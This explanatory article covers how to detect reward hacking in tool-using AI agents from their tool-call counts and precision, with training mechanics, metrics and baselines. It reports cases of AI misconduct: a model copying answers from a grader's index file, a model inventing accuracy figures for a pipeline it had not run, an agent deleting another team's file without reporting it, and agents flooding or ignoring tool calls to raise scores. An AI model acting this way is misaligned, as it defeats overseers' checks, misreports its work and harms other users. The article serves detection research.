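# Detecting reward hacking in tool-using AI agents from the number and precision of their tool calls

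## How tool-using agents are trained and how their rewards are gamed

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that can send requests to outside programs, such as search engines, code interpreters or databases, while it works on a task. Each request is one tool call. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so an agent can learn to raise it without getting better at the task. When this happens, there are often signs of it in the agent's tool calls.

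### A search agent at work

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small open language models to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A prompt of a few sentences instructs the model to reason first, search if it finds it lacks some knowledge, and put its final answer between two answer markers. The prompt allows unlimited searches, but the surrounding software allows only a fixed number of actions.

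Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. The model writes a little reasoning and then a query, perhaps the film's title and the word "director", between a pair of search markers. At the closing marker, the software pauses the model, runs the query and adds the top three passages to the transcript. The model finds the director's name in them and writes a second query about that person. It receives three more passages, finds a birthplace and writes it between the answer markers.

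That is one episode, a complete attempt at a question from the prompt to the final answer. It contained two tool calls. The agent was given the question and wrote the queries itself. An episode can also end without an answer if the agent uses up its actions. If the model writes something that is neither a query nor an answer, the software adds a stock line telling it to rethink, which also counts as an action.

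### Training on a score

When the episode ends, a program compares the answer with a reference answer. Jin and colleagues used exact match, which scores 1 if the two strings agree and 0 if they don't. Many other developers add a small reward for correct formatting. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reward for research agents as a weighted sum, λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer, where the format term checks that tags and tool calls are well formed. Neither term depends on whether the agent used what it retrieved.

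A score of 1 is not very informative by itself, since the question may have been easy. The training algorithm needs something to compare it with. A popular choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains by way of a small example. The model attempts the same question several times, typically eight or sixteen but here only four, and the attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The group's mean is 0.5. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

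advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation here is also 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Verma's example is a mathematics question, but the table below applies the same scores to a search agent. The behaviour in the second column is invented.

| Episode | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched twice, read the passages, answered correctly | 1 | +1 |
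| 2 | Searched twice, misread a passage, answered wrongly | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Answered from memory, wrongly | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Answered from memory, correctly | 1 | +1 |

The update raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in episodes 1 and 4 and lowers it for those in episodes 2 and 3. A cap, usually around 20%, limits how much one step can change any token's probability. Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the calculation because the model did not write them. They trained some agents with GRPO and others with an older method, PPO, which estimates the expected score with a second neural network instead of a group of episodes.

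This procedure reinforces high-scoring episodes regardless of how the agent got the score. Episode 4 was a lucky guess or a memorised fact, but it gets the same score as episode 1. The advantage also applies to the whole episode, so if the agent in episode 1 had run a third, pointless search before answering, training would have reinforced that search as much as the two that found the birthplace. Over thousands of questions, much of this noise cancels out because pointless searches also occur in episodes with wrong answers. Training therefore strengthens whatever behaviour tends to go with a higher score than other attempts at the same question got, whether that is careful searching or a trick that satisfies the scoring program.

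When every attempt in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. But if the reward has more than one term, attempts that are equally correct can still get different scores because of a minor term. Suppose all four answers are wrong, but two of the episodes earn 0.1 for tidy formatting. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, and formatting pushes the model as strongly as correctness did in the table. On questions that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong, it learns only from the minor terms.

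### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The designers of a search agent want it to find information and report it accurately. Training instead maximises exact match on a fixed set of questions. This is a proxy reward, a computable score used in place of the intended goal. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the wider class of cases in which an agent satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. The term "reward hacking" emphasises exploits aimed at the reward or the measurement itself.

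In one of Thaman's cases, an agent received a 50-megabyte service log and had to write out the identifiers of certain records. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls to parse the log, filter it, remove duplicates, and write the file. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model instead listed the contents of the task folder, found an index file that belonged to the grader, and copied the finished answer from it in two calls. The output was correct. Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so this run counts as both a success and an exploit. When the same agent could not access the grader's folder, it did the work honestly.

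The definition of reward hacking does not require bad intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. Thaman found that in 72% of the exploiting runs, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, and the model often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In another case, a model invented plausible accuracy figures for a machine-learning pipeline it had not run, and gave a shortage of time as its reason.

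Reinforcement learning may make this worse. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but the result is consistent with the mechanism above.

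Current agents vary widely in how often they hack their rewards. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reported the high end of the same results: 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to be meaningful.

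These figures cover cheating of every kind, and most of it need not change the number of tool calls. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The harm would be the same however many calls the agent made. The rates also depend on a reviewer recognising the cheat. In its own evaluations, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a language model review the full record of each run. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss cases.

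### Two agents with the same accuracy

Evaluators can use outcome measures and behavioural measures. An outcome measure scores only the result, and the standard example is exact-match accuracy on held-out questions (questions kept out of training). A behavioural measure is computed from what the agent did during the episode, and the number of tool calls is about the simplest example.

Verma argues for collecting both by comparing two versions of a search agent with the same exact-match accuracy. The first bases its answers on passages it retrieves, while the second never uses the search engine and relies on what it memorised in training. Accuracy cannot distinguish them, nor does it show whether an agent repeated a failed query or whether the retrieved text supports the answer (its grounding). Verma expects the second agent to fail as soon as the questions go beyond what it memorised, and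 the first to cope.

This pair is only an illustration, and the results of Jin and colleagues suggest that how often such a tie would occur depends heavily on the questions. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with and without a search engine. Averaged over seven datasets, exact match was 0.431 with search and 0.276 without. The gap was fairly small on TriviaQA (0.638 against 0.539) but larger on PopQA (0.457 against 0.202), which has many questions about obscure subjects. So a model that guesses from memory can look almost as good as one that searches when the test set covers well-known facts, but obscure questions will usually expose the guessing. An evaluator who does not know which kind of test set is in use has good reason to look at the searches directly.

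Two agents can have nearly the same accuracy even though one makes twice as many tool calls as the other. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) compares rewards for agents that work with images as well as text. An agent trained on answer correctness alone reached an average accuracy of 69.63 with 3.11 calls per question, while one trained with additional reward terms for useful, non-repeated calls reached 69.69 with 1.55. The accuracy-only result came from an older run on a smaller pool of data, so the reward may not account for the whole difference in calls.

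### What gaming looks like in the calls

The agent with 3.11 calls may only have been wasteful, so its call count doesn't show that it was hacking its reward. Reward hacking occurs when the score no longer reflects the goal, and a call count can be evidence of this but can't establish it alone. Jin and colleagues saw their agent search more as training went on, while its reward also rose, most likely because it was learning to use a search engine. A falling count can be just as harmless if the agent has stopped requesting things it doesn't need.

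With that in mind, three patterns deserve attention.

One way agents game a reward is by making too many calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry agents, describes a run that rewarded the agent for covering the calls on a verified list and did not penalize extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question, while the list averaged 3.15. In 97% of episodes it ran out of budget before answering. Calling everything was the surest way to cover the list, and the reward gave the agent no reason to stop.

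An agent may also make very few calls, because one perfunctory search, or none, can earn most of the available reward. One of Verma's search agents, for example, settled at about one query per question while its held-out accuracy dropped. The o3 run that copied the grader's index was similar, using two calls where an honest solution took eight. A low count is harder to interpret than a high one, because a competent agent also makes few calls on an easy question.

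The remaining pattern is hard to detect by counting calls, because the agent makes a normal number of them but doesn't use the results. Ma and colleagues call the general problem tool-call hacking, and define it as earning high reward through well-formed calls and correct answers while the reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools returned. Sometimes the agent overuses one favourite tool. In other cases the calls have almost no effect on the answer, which can be tested by changing the search results in a way that ought to matter and checking whether the reasoning or the answer changes. Ma and colleagues think search tools are especially prone to this problem. When an agent runs code, a wrong value or an error message is usually easy to see, whereas a retrieved passage affects the answer only if the model uses it. An agent could send two sensible queries for every question, exactly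 as many as the questions need, and still give the same answers if the search engine returned irrelevant pages.

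## Counting tool calls and scoring their precision

Any count of tool calls depends on decisions that papers often leave unstated, such as whether a failed request counts, whether five search strings in one request count as one call or five, and how to treat episodes that run out of budget. An evaluator who keeps a full record of each episode can make these decisions later and change them if they turn out badly.

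### What to log

Verma logged one line for every episode of a search agent. In the sample line, the agent answered a question about the capital of Burkina Faso. It took three turns, sent the queries "capital of burkina", "burkina faso capital city" and "ouagadougou", and answered with a sentence that named the right city. The answer scored 0 on exact match, because the sentence was not identical to the reference answer, and 0.31 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The log marks the answer as grounded and the failure as imprecise extraction, which shows that the search worked and the problem was only in the answer's wording.

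| Logged field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Question identifier and dataset | Breaking errors down by benchmark |
| Exact match, F1 and each reward term | Separating success at the task from points for behaviour |
| Text of every query | Finding excess searches, repeats and queries that drift off the question |
| Number of calls and turns | Measuring cost and spotting floods of calls |
| Identifiers of retrieved documents | Checking retrieval quality and spotting searches that return the same pages |
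| Grounding score | Telling answers from evidence apart from answers from memory |
| Failure class | Telling retrieval failures apart from extraction and formatting failures |
| Hash of the transcript | Reproducing the parser's decisions |

A hash can't restore the text it identifies, so the transcript is worth keeping too. Several of the measures below also require a separate entry for each call, listing its turn, tool, full arguments and returned text, and whether it ran or failed. Each episode needs a note of why it ended, because an agent that answered can make the same number of calls as one that hit a limit.

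This information can be awkward to extract. In Verma's setup, the reward function received only the episode's text and the reference answer, so the code had to recover the queries and count the calls by searching the text for the markers around each call and result. A parsing mistake affects the reward as well as the log. A text-only parser also can't distinguish a genuine tool result from one the model wrote itself, unless the surrounding software stops the model from writing those markers.

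Verma used verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* lists four inputs, including one for extra information, where verl's current source code now puts the number of turns. But a turn is not always one call, so the parser still has to count the calls. The same code strips special tokens when it converts the model's output to text. If a model's tokenizer classes the tool-call markers as special tokens, the parser will find no calls, and the log will show no searches even if the agent made some.

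The safest approach is probably to compare the transcript with a log that the tool server writes itself. The server records the calls that ran, while the transcript also contains requests too badly formed to reach the server.

### What counts as one call

In Jin and colleagues' search agent, each turn contains one call and each call contains one query, so counting turns, calls or queries gives the same total. In many newer agents, these counts can differ. *W&D* (2026) prompts a research agent to make several calls in a single response. *KnowGPO* (2026) gives its agent a search tool that accepts up to five queries per call. In *ParallelSearch* (2025), the model writes several sub-queries in one search request, and the software splits them and runs them at the same time. *Dr.Credit* (2026) allows exactly one call per research turn, but that call may contain two queries or two web addresses.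 With 20 turns, the last reserved for the answer, its agent can make at most 19 calls but send up to 38 queries.

An agent that used to send five queries in five calls and now sends all five in one call has cut its calls per question by 80% while doing the same searching.

The choice of unit can also affect comparisons between deployed systems. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected chatbot conversations from 613 volunteers. When the chatbots searched, the median number of queries per user prompt ranged from 2 for Claude to 4 for Grok, so by this count Claude searched the least. But Claude sent one query per round, while ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several at once, so Claude went through many more rounds. When Amani and colleagues ran models from the same four companies through their APIs, only OpenAI's model still sent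 parallel queries. The pattern therefore seems to depend partly on the software and instructions around the model. Reporting queries and rounds separately is sensible, as is comparing two agents only when they run in the same software.

Failed requests are harder to handle. Some are malformed, so the software can't parse them as calls, and others parse but produce an error when the tool runs. *One Policy Is Enough* reports the share of calls that parse in a separate column. Its fully trained agents reach 100%, but their calls can still fail. In one training episode, the agent mistyped an argument name, read the error message and sent the call again with the correct name. It can't have copied this behaviour from the verified call lists it had imitated earlier, because they contain only successful calls.

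Most people would want an agent to correct a failed tool call and try again. But if failed calls count, doing so lowers the agent's precision, and if they don't, an agent that sends many junk requests looks efficient. A reasonable compromise is to include failed calls in the total, report their share separately, and class a retry as a duplicate only if its arguments are unchanged. An identical retry may still be sensible after a network timeout, which is one reason to log the error message.

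A cap on tool calls also affects the average number of calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research tasks, with a cap of 20 calls. The model averaged 8.26 calls per question, including failed episodes. It used all 20 calls in 15.6% of episodes, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. These capped episodes contributed 3.11 of the 8.26 calls, so the other episodes averaged only about 6.1. If the cap had been 30 and the capped episodes had used all 30, the average would have been about 9.8 with no change in the model.

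For this reason, a call count should be reported with the cap and the share of episodes that reached it. Leaving out failures removes the episodes that matter most here. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for map and spatial analysis, computes its efficiency score only over successfully executed tasks, which is fine for comparing working solutions but would hide most runaway episodes. In *Dr.Credit*, if the agent reaches the cap without a valid report, the software stops the tool use and has the model write the report from what it has collected, so an evaluator who looked only for missing answers would find hardly any of these episodes.

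### The formulas

Suppose an agent is asked for the population of the town where a film's director was born. This needs three searches, one each for the director, the birthplace and the population. The agent makes eight calls. It runs the director search three times and the other two searches twice each, and the remaining call is malformed. It then answers correctly.

| Measure | Formula | In this episode |
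|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | calls made ÷ questions | 8 ÷ 1 = 8 |
| Query precision | calls that match a needed call or return relevant evidence ÷ calls made | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
| Productive-call ratio | calls that change the task's state or supply information the agent then uses ÷ calls made | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
| Duplicate share | calls that repeat an earlier call in the episode ÷ calls made | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |
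| Never-answered share | episodes that end without an answer ÷ all episodes | 0 ÷ 1 = 0% |
| Normalised entropy of tool choice | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ÷ log K | undefined with one tool |

The entropy formula comes from Ma and colleagues, who track it during training to see whether a research agent is coming to rely on one tool. Here pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of available tools. The result is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. With four tools and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.68. No single value is correct, because questions that web search answers best should produce a low one. The value also depends on how many tools are available. An agent that divides its calls evenly among four tools scores 1, but adding a fifth tool that it doesn't need lowers the score to 0.86.

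Precision is undefined when an episode contains no calls, since the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, leave their version undefined for agents without the relevant tools. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to reason with a calculator, replaces a denominator of zero with one, so an episode without calls scores 0. If the average excludes undefined episodes, an agent can stop searching on nine questions out of ten and still have excellent precision from the tenth. Precision should therefore be reported with the number of episodes that had no calls.

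The duplicate share needs a rule for what counts as a repeat. In their reward, Ye and colleagues count a call as a repeat if it uses the same tool with the same arguments as an earlier call, ignoring differences in formatting. For analysis they use a looser rule based on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both. A call is a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call, its arguments have a similarity of at least 0.8, and the returned text has a similarity of at least 0.9 to some earlier result. The condition on the returned text avoids penalizing an agent for checking a page again when the page has changed.

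Rules like this miss paraphrases. The first two Burkina Faso queries in Verma's log are for the same information but share two of five distinct words, a similarity of 0.4. A rule can also be too broad. The duplicate column in *One Policy Is Enough* counts repeats of a tool the agent has already used. Taken literally, that would include looking up two different compounds in the same database.

*LAMMI-Pathology* (2026) compares pairs of calls instead. It divides the number of pairs that use the same tool and have a similarity above 0.7 by the number of possible pairs. In the episode above, that gives 5 of 28 pairs, or 18%. If all four repeats had been copies of the director search, it would be 10 of 28, or 36%, although the agent would have wasted the same number of calls. The pairwise rate therefore gives some indication of whether the agent is stuck on one request, but it is not a share of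 calls and shouldn't be compared with one.

Even a good duplicate rule finds only some of the unnecessary calls. Ye and colleagues used a language model as a judge to label 7,964 calls. Their near-duplicate rule flagged 1,307 of them, and the judge considered 99.8% of those removable, so the rule rarely flags a necessary call. But the judge considered 61.0% of all the untrained model's calls removable. Many of these were searches on side issues or further checks of a fact the agent had already confirmed.

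### Deciding which calls were useful

To compute query precision or the productive-call ratio, an evaluator has to assess each call. The evaluator can compare the call with a gold call chain (a verified list of the calls that suffice), check whether the returned text is relevant, or judge whether the call helped the agent finish the task.

A gold call chain makes scoring easy and repeatable, but someone has to write it. *EgoBench* (2026) tests assistants that watch first-person video and operate databases for shops, kitchens and warehouses. Two people independently wrote the call chain for each task. They agreed 96.92% of the time, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. Call chains also go out of date when tools query live services. *One Policy Is Enough* dropped 57 of 1,623 training questions because the tools no longer returned the recorded values.

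The evaluator must then choose a matching rule, and this can change the result more than the agent's behaviour does. In the population episode:

| Matching rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| Each needed call can be matched once, all calls count | 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% |
| The same, without the malformed call | 3 ÷ 7 = 43% |
| Any call that matches some needed call is correct | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% |
| Repeats merged, malformed call left out | 3 ÷ 3 = 100% |

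*One Policy Is Enough* and *EgoBench* both count repeated calls in the denominator. The formula in *ARCHER* credits any call that matches some gold call, so a repeat can earn credit again, although its matching rule also checks the call's position, which would exclude some repeats. *LAMMI-Pathology* compares the set of expected tools with the set of tools used, so the agent above scores 100% however often it repeats a search. Merging repeats may be reasonable for testing whether an agent picks suitable tools, but it is a poor choice for detecting reward hacking because it removes the repeated calls that would be evidence of it.

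A more serious problem with a gold chain is that there is often more than one good route to an answer. The highest precision in *EgoBench* is 8.92%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 8.40%. Some of the unmatched calls are no doubt brute-force exploration, which the measure is meant to expose. But an agent in an unfamiliar database also has to look around, which the person who wrote the gold chain didn't need to do because they already knew where everything was. Low precision is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless an honest agent scores much higher on the same tasks.

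Judging relevance avoids this, since any query that returns useful text counts, whatever route it belongs to. Each result needs a label, from a person, a language model or a list of facts to look for. Ye and colleagues give each training task a short checklist of required evidence, and a language model checks whether each item appears in anything the tools returned. They score whole episodes this way, but an evaluator could apply the same check to single calls.

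Scoring precision by relevance also credits calls that return evidence the agent already has. All seven valid calls in the population episode returned relevant text, so precision is 87.5% unless the rule credits only new evidence. The score also depends on the search engine. A well-written query scores badly if the index doesn't contain the answer, and Verma traced most of one agent's failures on questions about obscure subjects to a retriever that did not find the right pages.

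An agent can also retrieve relevant text without using it. In one GAIA episode that Ye and colleagues describe, the agent needed yearly figures for a number of countries. Six searches returned a link to a World Bank table with those figures, but the agent never opened it, used all 20 of its calls and gave no answer. Scoring by relevance would count several of those searches as useful, although the judge found that only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task.

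The productive-call ratio is meant to capture this difference. Iskandar and Gamez define a call as useful if it raises the probability that the agent solves the task. Measuring that directly would mean restarting the agent many times from just before and just after each call. Instead, they show a language model the record without the call, then with it, and ask whether the chance of success went up. They divide the number of useful calls by the total number of calls and name the result "tool efficiency".

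They tried this on 25 software repair tasks in which agents could consult error logs, developers' chat messages and project tickets. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the judge labelled 52 of 79 log calls useful, but only 7 of 49 chat calls and 23 of 76 ticket calls. With all three tools, the agent solved 8 tasks. It solved 9 when they removed chat and tickets, and 6 when they removed the logs as well. These results give the labels some support, but differences of one to three tasks out of 25 are too small to validate the judge by themselves. The method also covers only calls that read information. Iskandar and Gamez didn't count calls that edit files, and say they haven't yet found a way to assess them.

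A judge's rating of a tool call depends on how much of the episode it is given. Iskandar and Gamez give their judge nothing after the call, so it can credit a promising result that the agent went on to ignore. Ye and colleagues give theirs the whole episode and the reference answer. This lets it check what the agent did with each result, but hindsight can make a sensible search that found nothing useful look like waste. The full record is better for detecting calls that contribute nothing, though the resulting ratio is likely to understate precision somewhat.

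Citations seem to be an easier way to establish whether an agent used a tool result. Ma and colleagues require their agent to state after every tool result whether it helped and, if so, to cite the helpful passages by identifier. A program can check that the tags are well formed and the identifiers exist, but an agent could pass that check by citing passages it then ignores. Citations can also leave out results that were used. Amani and colleagues found that a non-trivial share of the claims in chatbot answers came from search results that the answers did not cite.

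### How volume and precision are linked

Precision against a gold call chain is not independent of the number of calls. Let N be the number of calls made, G the number of gold calls, and M the number of gold calls that the agent matched. Then

precision = M ÷ N

recall = M ÷ G

and dividing recall by precision cancels M:

recall ÷ precision = N ÷ G

In the population episode, recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%. Recall divided by precision is 1 ÷ 0.375, or 2.67, the same as 8 ÷ 3. *RS-Claw* (2026), a study of agents that analyse satellite images, reports N ÷ G as "efficiency", so a higher score there means the agent is less efficient.

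If recall is close to 100%, precision is simply G ÷ N. It is then the call count in another form, and an evaluator who presents a high count and a low precision as two separate warning signs has counted one sign twice. When recall is lower, precision does add something. *EgoBench* publishes precision and F1 (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall), from which one can recover recall:

recall = F1 × precision ÷ (2 × precision − F1)

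By this calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 68% of the gold calls, and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B made about 19%. Dividing these figures by the models' precisions of 8.40% and 2.23% shows that both made roughly eight calls for every gold call. The fourfold difference in precision therefore comes from how many of the gold calls each model made.

The identity holds only if every figure is based on the same calls. It fails if repeated calls count as correct in precision but not in recall. In the population episode, a precision of 87.5% would then imply 1.14 calls per gold call, but the agent made 2.67. The identity can therefore be used to check published tables. For the chemistry agent that called everything, recall and precision imply about 15.7 calls per question, but the table gives 18.33, which is also more than the stated budget of 16. The table's columns therefore can't all be based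 on the same calls.

### Averaging over questions

Suppose the agent gets a second question that needs one call, and it makes exactly that call, for a precision of 100%. Averaging the two questions gives (37.5% + 100%) ÷ 2, or 69%. Pooling the calls gives 4 correct calls out of 9, or 44%. Both methods are legitimate, but averaging gives every question the same weight, while pooling gives every call the same weight, so one very long episode can dominate the pooled figure.

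The gap between the two methods can be large. With all three information sources, GPT-5.3-Codex had a mean tool efficiency of 0.359 per episode, while pooling its calls gives 82 ÷ 204, or 0.402. With only the error logs, the mean was 0.720 and the pooled figure was 58 ÷ 87, or 0.667. Removing the two less useful sources thus raised efficiency by 0.36 using the per-episode mean and by 0.26 using pooled calls.

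*GeoAgentBench* reports its efficiency score both pooled and averaged over questions, which is good practice when looking for reward hacking. The recall–precision identity applies to the pooled figures but generally fails for the averages. A few very long episodes affect the pooled figure more strongly, while the average shows how the agent behaves on a typical question. If pooled precision is well below the average, as in the two-question example, the wasted calls are concentrated in the long episodes, and those are the transcripts to read first.

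## How many calls to expect and how large a sample shows a change

An agent that makes eight calls per question may be making far more calls than it needs, or the questions may require that many. To tell which, an evaluator needs an expected count for comparison and enough questions to rule out chance as the cause of any difference.

### Choosing a baseline

The most direct way to estimate how many calls a task should take is to count the calls in its gold call chain. In the chemistry benchmark used in *One Policy Is Enough*, these chains have two to six calls. But a competent agent will often make more calls than the chain contains, and most benchmarks don't include gold chains.

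Comparing the same model before and after training is a better way to see what training changed. The chemistry researchers tested three general-purpose models with their software before and after training them on the chemistry questions. The call counts below are estimates, calculated as 3.15 (the average length of a gold chain) × recall ÷ precision.

| Model | Precision before | Recall before | Calls before | Precision after | Recall after | Calls after |
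|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 84.9% | 7.3 | 96.3% | 95.6% | 3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.1% | 86.2% | 3.2 | 96.3% | 95.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.9% | 73.8% | 2.6 | 96.3% | 95.1% | 3.1 |

Before it had received any reward for chemistry, Llama-3.1-8B already made more than twice as many calls as the chains, so its low precision can't be a sign of gaming that reward. An evaluator who saw only a trained Llama agent with a precision of 40% might well blame the reward for behavior that was there before training. By contrast, the chemistry run that called every tool started from Qwen-2.5-7B, which was fairly precise before training, so training did cause the excess calls in that run.

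The baseline has to run in the same software as the agent under test. In the separate setup used for CheMatAgent, an earlier chemistry system, the same untrained Llama had a precision of 60.0% and a recall of 38.3%, which implies about two calls per question instead of seven.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, found a more extreme case while training a small coding agent. In the first software they tried, about 96% of the untrained model's episodes reached the turn limit, and it solved 8.3% of its tasks. The model was mostly struggling with the editing tool and the special action for finishing, though it looked like a runaway agent. With simpler tools and an easier way to stop, it solved 37.2%. A much larger model solved 66.5% with both setups.

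Even the direction of a change in the number of calls can depend on the software the agent runs in. Training raised the coding agent's average from 37.8 steps to 62.9 in the software it trained in (a step is one model response, which usually contains one call). In a different program, which offered only a command line, the average fell from 100.5 to 87.1 after training. In both programs, the agent solved more tasks after training.

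An evaluator can also use a different model they trust as the reference policy. But good models differ in how much they search, and some deployed models search more than necessary without reward hacking. A difference between two models is therefore weaker evidence of reward hacking than a difference between two versions of the same model.

### Earlier checkpoints and legitimate rises

During training, the most convenient baseline is an earlier checkpoint. Verma treats a turn count above 1.5 times the baseline as a warning of collapse, but describes this threshold as a rule of thumb for a series of failed runs. In those runs, the number of turns per episode became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell, which left time to save a checkpoint and intervene.

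The coding agent would have set off this alarm for no good reason. Kim and colleagues trained it in five rounds and tested every checkpoint on the same 500 software tasks:

| Checkpoint | Mean steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.8 | 39.4% |
| Round 1 | 20.1 | 48.2% |
| Round 2 | 30.2 | 53.4% |
| Round 3 | 33.7 | 58.3% |
| Round 4 | 43.4 | 58.6% |
| Round 5 | 62.9 | 61.6% |

The final checkpoint took 1.66 times as many steps as the untrained model and solved the most tasks. A review for cheating found attempts in at most 3.0% of episodes, far too few to explain a gain of 22 points. Part of the last rise in steps probably occurred because Kim and colleagues doubled the number of turns allowed in training, from 75 to 150, before the fifth round.

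A higher limit can also improve the agent directly. When Verma raised a search agent's cap to four turns, its accuracy on questions that need several searches rose by about 15 percentage points. The agent had been running out of turns before it could look up the second fact. Some of the gain may have come from the extra training Verma ran after raising the cap. Either way, a call count measured under the old cap is no longer a usable baseline.

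Another of Verma's agents began to search more without a change in its cap. An earlier version had answered none of the questions correctly on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions each chain several facts together. The later version issued 2.5 queries per question and got 6.7% right. More queries are desirable on such questions, and the rise plausibly reflects learning. But the accuracy figure comes from about 36 questions, so it represents two or three correct answers. Even three out of 36 against none out of 36 could easily be luck (p = 0.24 on Fisher's exact test), so this result doesn't establish that the agent had become better at MuSiQue.

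### Comparing like with like

An average over a mixed set of questions can hide a change in the agent. Suppose half the questions need one search and half need four, and a good agent makes exactly that many, for an average of 2.5. A later checkpoint makes two or three searches whatever the question, and also averages 2.5, but it searches more than it needs to on the easy questions and stops too early on the hard ones. The average can also rise when the agent hasn't changed, if the new test set has more hard questions.

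Evaluators should therefore report call counts separately by difficulty. They can group questions by the length of the gold chain, by dataset, or by how often the reference policy solves them. Labels such as "multi-step" are only a rough guide, because difficulty can also depend on how a task is worded. Kim and colleagues describe one programming task in three ways, with the same code, correct fix and tests. Their agent never solved the version with vague requirements, solved the precise version half the time, and always solved the version that named the faulty method and gave an input that broke it.

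When questions are grouped by solve rate, using the same attempts for the grouping and the baseline biases the comparison. Some questions end up in the hard group only because the reference policy was unlucky on them, and these will tend to look easier next time even if the new agent is no better. Using separate attempts for the grouping avoids this.

The strictest way to control for difficulty is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same question. Across different questions, failures often contain more calls because hard questions take more calls and are easier to get wrong. Kim and colleagues kept 1,415 groups of the coding agent's training episodes in which the same version of the agent had both solved and failed the same task. They averaged each behaviour separately for passes and failures within each group, then weighted all groups equally.

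Successful attempts were 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed ones to run a test after the last edit, and 5.3 points more likely to run a test at all. The two groups were about equally likely to inspect the code before the first edit and to make several calls at once. This suggests that test runs are more worth counting than the other two behaviors, although Kim and colleagues warn that the associations may not be causal.

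The method has a serious weakness for detecting reward hacking because it relies on the score to identify successes. If some successes are exploits, the exploits will look like good practice. The o3 run that copied the grader's answer in two calls would have counted as evidence that short episodes succeed. The comparison therefore needs a score that the agent couldn't game, such as one from hidden tests or a manual check. The comparison also leaves out questions that the agent always solves or always fails, where minor reward terms have the most influence on training.

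### What distance from the baseline means

Comparing an agent with a reference policy also has a theoretical basis. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal when the agent behaves as they expect. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the goal is short journeys. Average speed is a sensible proxy as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars stopped on the slip road, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left everyone behind them stuck.

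Their definition has two parts. Let π₀ be the reference policy, R the true reward and P the proxy. P is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with R is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that π₀ visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for P, earns less true reward on average than π₀ did:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

J is the average reward, with later steps discounted. This definition is stricter than the ordinary meaning of reward hacking because it excludes agents that exploit their reward but still do better than the reference policy.

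Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

ΔR ≥ (1 ÷ r) × (ΔP − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

ΔR and ΔP are the changes in average true and proxy reward between π₀ and π, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under π₀. The last term measures how far behaviour has moved. If μ(π) is the share of the time that policy π spends in each combination of state and action, then

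χ² = average, under π, of (μ(π) ÷ μ(π₀) − 1)

This divergence is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly if π often does things that π₀ rarely did. If π does something that π₀ never did, the theorem doesn't apply.

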